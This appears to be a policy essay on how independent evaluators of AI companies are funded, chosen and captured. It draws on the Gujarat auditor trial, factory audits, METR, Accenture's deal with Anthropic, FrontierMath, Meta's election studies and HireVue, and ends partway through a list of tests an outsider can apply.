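In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken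 all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the usual rules.

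| | Usual arrangement | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None until the end of the trial | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
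| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors got 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the control plants, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the usual system. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers put the figure at 59%. Auditors also placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

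The treatment made such false readings about 80% less likely. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at treatment plants than at control plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Some false reporting continued under the treatment. Auditors still placed 39% of treatment plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

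About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits did not clearly rise. The size of the effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The plants had good reason to fear honest reports, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

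#### Which part worked?

The treatment plants got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. The researchers doubted that some of these would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one even if somebody else paid. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won auditors more business, and an auditor assigned at random would still skimp on the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

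The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is separate evidence on its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But all the auditors in that group got the bonus at once, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

#### Would it work for AI?

AI evaluators lack some advantages that the Gujarat auditors had. Legal limits on particle emissions are numerical, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. Nobody has set a comparable limit for misalignment, and two honest evaluators can disagree about the same evidence. A back-check of an AI evaluation would have to focus on work that others can repeat, for example by rerunning a sample of the tests or rereading the transcripts behind a conclusion.

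Random checks also work best when there are many audits. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year, which meant 45 visits. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of being checked, the team's chance of going the whole year unchecked would be $0.8^{45}$, or about 0.004%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completes five assessments a year would have a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of avoiding any check. For the most important assessments, it would be safer to have a second evaluator repeat part of the work every time.

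In this trial, honest reports reduced pollution in a place where the regulator punished the worst offenders. Better-paid and better-chosen AI evaluators would probably write more accurate reports, but the trial gives little reason to expect companies to change their behaviour if nobody can penalise them.

### Factory audits

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from other companies' factories often have auditors check those factories for child labour, locked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits were paid for either by the brand or by the factory or its agent.

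Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or agent paid for the audit, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Both figures come from comparing audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain them.

Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no back-checks and didn't randomly assign who paid, so fewer reported violations could mean a lenient auditor or a safer factory. They learned in interviews that the brand usually decided who paid and that the factory's record of violations didn't drive the decision, which makes leniency the more likely explanation.

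The effect is small compared with the one in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but one plausible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and wanted to know about problems, so even a factory that paid for its audit had little room to shop around for an auditor. If so, letting a company choose its monitor is more dangerous than having it pay the fee.

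Better-trained audit teams also reported more violations, about 0.14 more for each additional training course their best-trained auditor had taken. Four courses were therefore associated with roughly the same difference as a change of payer. An AI company's critics would gain little from replacing a capable evaluator with a poorly trained one that has no financial conflicts of interest.

### Donations and free computing

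Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative run by TED), foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. AI companies give it no money, but they do provide substantial free computing in the form of tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models.

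METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. METR has also become stricter about donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by these employees or at their direction.

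According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt METR's independence, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR's donors do include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. Such donors have a much weaker interest in a favourable report than Anthropic does, but METR could answer the criticism by stating which of its large donors hold shares in the companies it assesses.

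A monitor that depends on donors might instead hesitate to report that a risk is low, because many people who give money to AI safety organisations already believe that AI is dangerous. METR has nonetheless reported that a risk was low in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that its donors don't determine its findings.

A fund could pay for METR's computing and replace the free tokens that companies give it. But METR can only buy access to public models. Unreleased models aren't for sale, so METR would still need the company's permission to test them.

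METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has written that the salaries at AI companies make it hard to recruit.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to embed evaluators. It said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year from each, nearly three times what METR's donors had committed in total.

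Anthropic's argument for paying is mainly about speed. It cited the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it had proposed in June. It also said that it remains responsible for its models' safety under the arrangement. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

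Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It knows how large organisations use AI, and it is big enough to survive losing one client's fee, whereas a small specialist might not be.

The main problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, the finding could hurt a product that Accenture earns money by installing. Tom's Guide pointed out that the evaluators' public letter had warned against this sort of relationship.

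That letter set three minimum conditions for evaluators. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. These conditions allow a company to pay an evaluator if the fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and would still fail it if someone else paid for the evaluation.

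In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. The fees for other services may not have caused Andersen's failure, but they gave it another reason to keep Enron happy. In 2002 the United States restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

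Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving Faculty's evaluators separate managers, barring them from bonuses linked to sales of Claude, and publishing the fee. Anthropic could pay for several years in advance and give up the right to end the contract over a finding. These steps would help, but Accenture's leaders would still know how much a bad report could cost the rest of the firm.

METR pays for its own team at Anthropic, so the company now hosts evaluators under two funding models. Anthropic could have both teams assess the same claim, then publish both answers. A single comparison couldn't show whether a difference came from funding or skill, but repeatedly milder verdicts from the team Anthropic pays would be a warning sign.

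### For-profit evaluators

Some evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Investors can fund much faster growth than most donors, but they expect a return. The companies with the most to spend on evaluation are the ones that build the models.

Credit-rating agencies have the same difficulty, because most of them charge the company whose debt they rate. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study, the ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator could reduce this pressure by selling its reports to insurers, investors or businesses that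 buy AI, but these customers can't give it access to the developer's records.

A company can also influence a field by funding the development of tests rather than paying for assessments. The Stack reported that Anthropic had offered to fund outsiders who develop evaluations, but that the company hadn't made clear how it would share the results with the rest of the industry. A dispute over one mathematics test shows why such details matter.

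### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models could solve under 2% of them. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch's paper didn't mention this.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding when they contributed. Some of them might have refused to help a company test and improve its models.

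Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch was holding those 50 back so that it could check models independently. Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would see the problems and how they would be used.

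In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the original announcement made the result look more independent than it was, since OpenAI owned the questions and only OpenAI had run the test.

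OpenAI's payment was probably the least harmful part of the arrangement, since somebody had to pay dozens of mathematicians and the money produced a useful test. The damage came from the secrecy, the company's ownership of the questions and the lack of a finished holdout set when OpenAI announced its score. Before it hires anyone, a monitor that accepts company money for a test should get written agreement that it can name the funder immediately, that it can keep a set of questions and answers hidden, and that the company won't train on the rest.

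### Pooled and government money

In a pooled system, money from several sources goes into a fund, and someone other than the company being assessed decides which evaluator gets it. METR already receives grants from pooled charitable funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Anthropic's long-term proposal could instead mean a fund that AI companies pay into, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or spending on training.

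The trial in Gujarat supports central payment when combined with other reforms, but it didn't test a compulsory charge on companies. The researchers had raised the money, so plants in the treatment group got their audits free. Companies that had to finance a fund would want a say in running it, and the largest contributor might get the most attention. To prevent this, the law could fix each company's contribution and give companies no seats on the body that chooses evaluators.

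A monitor funded by taxes does not depend on the company for any money, and AISI shows that a government can build a capable evaluator this way. But governments have their own interests. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and shown little wish to slow an industry that supports the economy. Such a government could cut an institute's budget after an inconvenient report. Funding the institute for several years at a time, from more than one government if possible, would make such a cut harder.

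A single fund could also gain too much control over oversight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but, according to The Straits Times, warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. To reduce this risk, the fund should support at least two evaluators on any important question.

### The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The most detailed proposal for independent auditors of AI companies is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Their main safeguards for independence are as follows:

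- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
- Researchers and funders would urgently explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

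Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. The nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. AI companies, charities, investors and insurers would pay for separate studies of audit quality, which could partly serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks.

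The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second level, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a view of the whole company. The highest level, which isn't yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any serious deception by the company. Grades like these would help readers of an audit, because even a financially independent auditor may have seen only what the company chose to show.

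Everyone in Gujarat knew who was paying the auditors, so disclosure would have changed little. The auditors already faced a limit on repeat work and the threat of losing their certification, but they still falsified readings on a large scale. The researchers got better reports when they changed who chose and paid the auditors and had others check their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats payment as a subject for exploration, which is understandable when no system exists, but the Gujarat results suggest that payment should probably be the first thing to reform.

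Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common. That is a reason for someone outside the field to set the standards and the fees, but it doesn't discredit the contributors' expertise.

### What the new laws change

Legislative proposals usually call for licensing private monitors. In June 2025 Fathom proposed a marketplace of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had earlier suggested a similar market in which companies buy regulation from licensed private firms. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

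Five measures show how far lawmakers have gone.

| Measure | Who selects the monitor | Who licenses it | Who pays | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer commissions the audit | No licensing scheme reported | In practice, the developer | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer, under Fathom's model | The state | The developer, under Fathom's model | Signed in September 2026 |
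| California AB 1405 | The registry doesn't decide this | The state registers auditors | The registry doesn't decide this | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The developer, under Fathom's model | The federal government | The developer, under Fathom's model | Introduced in July 2026; no passage reported |
| EU code of practice | The company | No licence, but evaluators must be qualified and independent | In practice, the company or the evaluator's own funders | In use since August 2025 |

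Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an audit, so they can't avoid scrutiny altogether, but it still lets them choose the auditor. A developer could interview several firms, learn how each interprets the rules and hire the most accommodating.

SB 813 sets up California's framework for IVOs. A 2025 draft would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a defence encourages developers to volunteer for certification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which will make it easier to identify them and trace complaints about them, but registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after enactment, so neither law was likely to have affected an audit by December 2026.

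Anthropic supported both California bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, but said it would prefer a federal requirement. The companies' support made the laws easier to pass, though it may also mean they don't expect the verifiers to cause them much trouble.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would bring IVOs into federal law. Fathom helped draft it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

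Companies can choose whether to sign the European code, and Meta refused. A company that signs has to seek qualified outside evaluators for its riskiest models, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company searched properly and found nobody. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model. Of all these arrangements, the Commission's power to appoint experts comes closest to taking the choice of monitor away from the company.

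Licensing is an improvement if the licensing body checks the monitors' work and withdraws licences from bad ones. But Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, and the regulator could revoke their licences. If developers choose and pay a licensed IVO, its incentives would resemble those of the auditors in the trial's control group.

California could use its new registry to copy more of the treatment. For each audit, a state body could pick at random from the registered auditors that have the right skills and no other business with the developer. The developer would pay a fixed fee into a state fund, and could reject one auditor if it gave a reason in public. A second auditor would then repeat part of the work. With so few capable evaluators, the choice might sometimes be between two or three organisations, but the developer still couldn't promise the next contract to the most lenient one.

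## Detecting capture

Changing who pays a monitor removes one reason for leniency, but a monitor can be captured without being paid by the company or being dishonest. It can truthfully answer a question the company chose, using data the company supplied, and give the company the publicity it wanted. To detect capture, outsiders therefore have to examine the monitor's relationship with the company as well as the report.

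The game-theoretic model in *Corporations and regulators* predicts capture when the company gains more from it than the regulator loses, because the two can then share the profit. Outsiders can do little to reduce the company's gain, but they can make capture easier to notice, which increases the monitor's loss.

### Six routes

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its report. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes academics who fear losing access and may withhold findings from data they scraped themselves in case a platform cuts off its official data feed. An outsider might notice signs of capture, such as a summary that is milder than the report's evidence or a monitor that is harsh only about companies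 whose cooperation it doesn't need.

Companies can also influence a result by deciding what the monitor studies. Meta agreed to give four academic laboratories data about its teenage users, but it barred them from asking which posts the teenagers saw. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories could do flawless work and still miss that harm. The sign of this kind of influence is that the report addresses a different question from the one that worried the company's own staff.

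A monitor that depends on the company's data will repeat the company's mistakes. Academics in Social Science One, an earlier programme for sharing Facebook data, waited almost two years for a data set. They had published several papers from it before they learned that it left out a large share of users. They had no other data to check it against, and nothing suggests that Facebook made the error on purpose. Readers can look for this dependence in reports where every important fact comes from the company.

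Evaluators and company staff often know each other. NPR found that METR discloses working from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. An evaluator may give friends the benefit of the doubt, or gradually accept their idea of what is normal. Some overlap is unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

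Undisclosed ties are a better warning sign than disclosed ones, and they may be common in research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received its funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The comparison is crude because some recipients may have published nothing and others many papers, but the team also found specific papers that did not disclose such ties.

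A company can influence its assessments without changing any monitor's views, by choosing monitors whose views already suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Their example is from heart medicine, where drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe. None of the scientists had to change a result. A later trial showed that some of the drugs increased deaths. Outsiders may see signs of this selection when a company repeatedly chooses monitors who use the same methods, or replaces one after a bad report.

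A company may use a monitor's name to vouch for more than the monitor checked. This can happen even when the monitor's report is excellent, if few people read it. The sign is an announcement that names the monitor but leaves out its verdict or overstates the scope of its assessment.

### Why cooperation makes capture easier

A company will share more with an inspector who knows the business, has some discretion and will be back next year, but the same conditions let the two do each other favours. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) makes this point and adds that the usual remedies for capture damage cooperation. If a regulator rotates its inspectors, for example, nobody stays long enough to build trust. Moving embedded evaluators out of an AI company every three months would weaken friendships, but the evaluators would leave just as they had learned where to look.

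To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a third party, such as a consumer or environmental group. It would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the same power to take the company to court. The regulator could still be flexible with the company, but the third party could object if flexibility turned into favouritism. A company could try to capture the third party too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. They also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable, presumably because a regulator that goes easy on trivial breaches may get more safety in return.

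A second evaluator could check for capture by reading everything the first one read, under the same confidentiality rules, and publishing only which conclusions it disputes, if any. This is more realistic than asking a campaign group to do the check, because AI companies would resist giving such a group their secrets. The second evaluator shouldn't depend on the company for future work, or it will have the same reasons to be lenient as the first.

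### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin led the outside team of 17. Their safeguards were stronger than most AI evaluators have:

- Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it.
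- The academics controlled the research designs, the interpretation and the wording of the papers, though Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds.
- They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.
- Meta's executives weren't supposed to see the results of the first papers until a few weeks before publication.
- Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years. He attended about 350 online meetings, interviewed participants and read emails and drafts.

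The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. They showed that changing people's feeds for about three months greatly changed what they saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

Wagner concluded, in an assessment published alongside the studies, that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but the arrangement was "independence by permission" and not a model for the future. He gave his reasons in an interview for Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics could switch off existing features, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new ones that might reduce polarisation. They had refused to become temporary Meta employees, so they never held the raw data. Meta had also drawn the team from scholars already connected with Social Science One.

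Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fitted this description, a team asked for data on who was connected to whom and did not get it. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. "You told us no," an academic replied, and the Meta researcher explained that another team on the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

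Meta also influenced which papers were published first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There were good reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals. But it meant the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's beliefs.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise the statistics. When people stopped using the platform, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, so they treated the result as not significant. In an earlier study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's own researchers had accepted any p-value below 0.1. The complaint is fair about the earlier study but weak about the election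 project, because the correction is good practice and the academics controlled the analysis.

#### The publicity

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms don't alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought he had gone beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but waited after Tucker and Stroud objected. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence" and quoted Wagner's summary of the results. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, teased Meta for using "independent" 18 times in its press release.

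#### The emergency changes

In one of the experiments, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a reverse chronological feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed, which Facebook's algorithm ranked, so the algorithm seemed to protect people from misinformation.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, which the paper on the experiment hadn't reported. Some of these "break-glass" measures made untrustworthy news less visible. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

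Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed's untrustworthy share would have been roughly $0.591/0.76 \approx 0.78$ times the chronological feed's, or about 22% lower instead of 41% lower.

The true effect could be smaller, because almost six weeks of the experiment came before the election. Meta also switched some measures off before the experiment ended, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). Jackson had helped write a leaked congressional memo that described 12 of the 63 measures. The effect could also be larger, since a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

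The academics replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the result to other periods. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results, and they stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that, according to Wagner, Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the project's researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

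The replies are accurate in what they say, but a reader of the original paper still couldn't have known that the algorithm in the comparison was partly an emergency version. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later preprint, makes the same complaint about the collaboration's other papers, arguing that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

None of this shows that Meta changed the algorithm to influence the study, or that the academics slanted their findings. Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims of voter fraud that November. But the academics' safeguards were designed mainly to keep them honest, and preregistration didn't commit Meta to keeping its product unchanged. AI evaluators face the same problem, since a company can update a model's filters or instructions during a test. They should ask for a dated log of every change and say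 in the report whether they got it.

The project was still producing papers in July 2026. One found that most users rarely saw posts from untrustworthy sources, and that removing such posts didn't measurably change beliefs. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warned that platforms might use the study to clear themselves of blame.

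### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the writer and mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client and representatives of minority and neurodivergent candidates about what could go wrong, then worked with HireVue on a list of fixes.

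ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes were complete without checking them. When HireVue (2021) announced the results in January, it called the same example "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

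Critics accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that this use overlapped substantially with what most candidates take, and that HireVue hadn't limited the auditors' access. HireVue had also named the use in its press release and made the report available, although VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* notes that readers had to sign a legal agreement first. These points answer the charge of secrecy but don't explain why HireVue called the use "representative" after its auditor had written that it might not be. O'Neil said she couldn't comment.

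One of the fixes shows why unchecked assurances matter. Candidates from some ethnic groups more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system set aside for a person to score. HireVue closed this gap by having the algorithm score short answers too. It told ORCAA it had first confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers to score them accurately. If that was wrong, the fix could have closed the gap while making things worse for the candidates it was meant to help.

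ORCAA doesn't seem to have been captured, because its report contains the evidence against HireVue's description. But it praised HireVue for volunteering, and it stated its main finding in a sentence that was easy to quote without the limits. A monitor can prevent this by putting the scope and the finding in the same sentence, such as "In the one use we examined, and without inspecting the code, we found no…" A company would then have to cut the sentence visibly to quote only the finding.

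Christo Wilson and colleagues published a cooperative audit of pymetrics in the same year, which is a useful comparison because pymetrics also paid for its audit. Wilson's team examined the source code, whereas ORCAA's didn't look at the technical details. Wilson's team also disclosed the funding and had secured the right to publish whatever it found.

Even so, four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the audit covered questions that both sides had agreed on. *Who audits the auditors* points out that it tested whether the software was socially biased, not whether it picked the best applicants. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditing organisation ForHumanity, was harsher, telling HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards, reports like these two were "a consulting gig". He is right that neither was an audit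 in the strict sense, but readers could rely more on the pymetrics findings because the auditors had checked the code themselves.

### Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI, whose products it rates. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to write guidance for families and teachers and to choose family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's online store, using Common Sense's ratings. Each later proposed its own California ballot measure on children's use of AI, and in January 2026 they agreed to back a joint one.

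These projects gave Common Sense a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill and linked OpenAI to a name parents trust. Common Sense says that expert reviewers decide its ratings without influence from product makers or its own funders and partners.

Its record partly supports that defence. In November 2025, an assessment it carried out with a Stanford University laboratory found ChatGPT unsafe for teenagers seeking mental-health support. But the assessment reached the same conclusion about Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, so the criticism didn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its rivals.

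Earlier that year, Common Sense had rated ChatGPT a moderate risk, Gemini's versions for children and teenagers high risk, and Meta AI unacceptable. Favouritism towards OpenAI, its partner, could have influenced these ratings, but differences between the products could also explain the whole ranking, and Claude, which is for adults only, got a better rating than ChatGPT. Common Sense could make its defence easier to check by publishing the full test conversations and having an organisation with no ties to OpenAI rescore a sample without knowing which company's chatbot produced each one.

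### What a clean report is worth

The possibility of capture changes how much a reader should infer from a clean report. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of having a serious safety problem, and tests find such a problem 80% of the time and never raise false alarms. In 100 such assessments, 30 companies have a problem and the tests find 24 of them. A monitor that has not been captured publishes those 24 bad findings and 76 clean reports, 6 of which miss a problem. The chance of a problem after a clean report is therefore 6 in 76, or about 8%.

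Now suppose that the monitor suppresses some bad findings and publishes clean reports instead. If it suppresses a share $s$ of them, the chance of a problem after a clean report is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.24s}{0.76 + 0.24s}$$

| Bad findings suppressed | Clean reports per 100 assessments | Clean reports where a problem exists | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 6 | 8% |
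| A quarter | 82 | 12 | 15% |
| Half | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

If the monitor suppresses everything, the reader learns nothing from a clean report, so the chance stays the same. The second row also applies to a reader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that this monitor suppresses everything and a three-in-four chance that it is free.

Better tests help little if the monitor still suppresses bad findings. If tests found 95% of problems instead of 80%, a clean report from a monitor that reported all its findings would lower the chance that a problem exists to about 2%. If the monitor suppressed half of its bad findings, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 18%, compared with 20% for the weaker tests.

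If monitors never raise false alarms, a bad finding is equally convincing from any monitor, because suppression can only hide bad findings. Readers therefore need less trust in METR to accept its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports than to accept its agreement that the risks were low.

How a company suppresses a finding also matters. If the company can block a report but can't have it changed to show no problems, then published reports that show no problems are as reliable as an independent monitor's, and a missing report is a warning sign. Readers can only notice a missing report if they expected it, so monitors should announce each assessment when it starts.

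### Tests an outsider can apply

1. **Read the company's announcement beside the report.** This takes an hour and would have caught HireVue's use of "representative". It can't show whether the monitor approved the wording. If the monitor publicly corrects an exaggeration, that is good evidence of independence, but a silent monitor may simply be bound by a contract.

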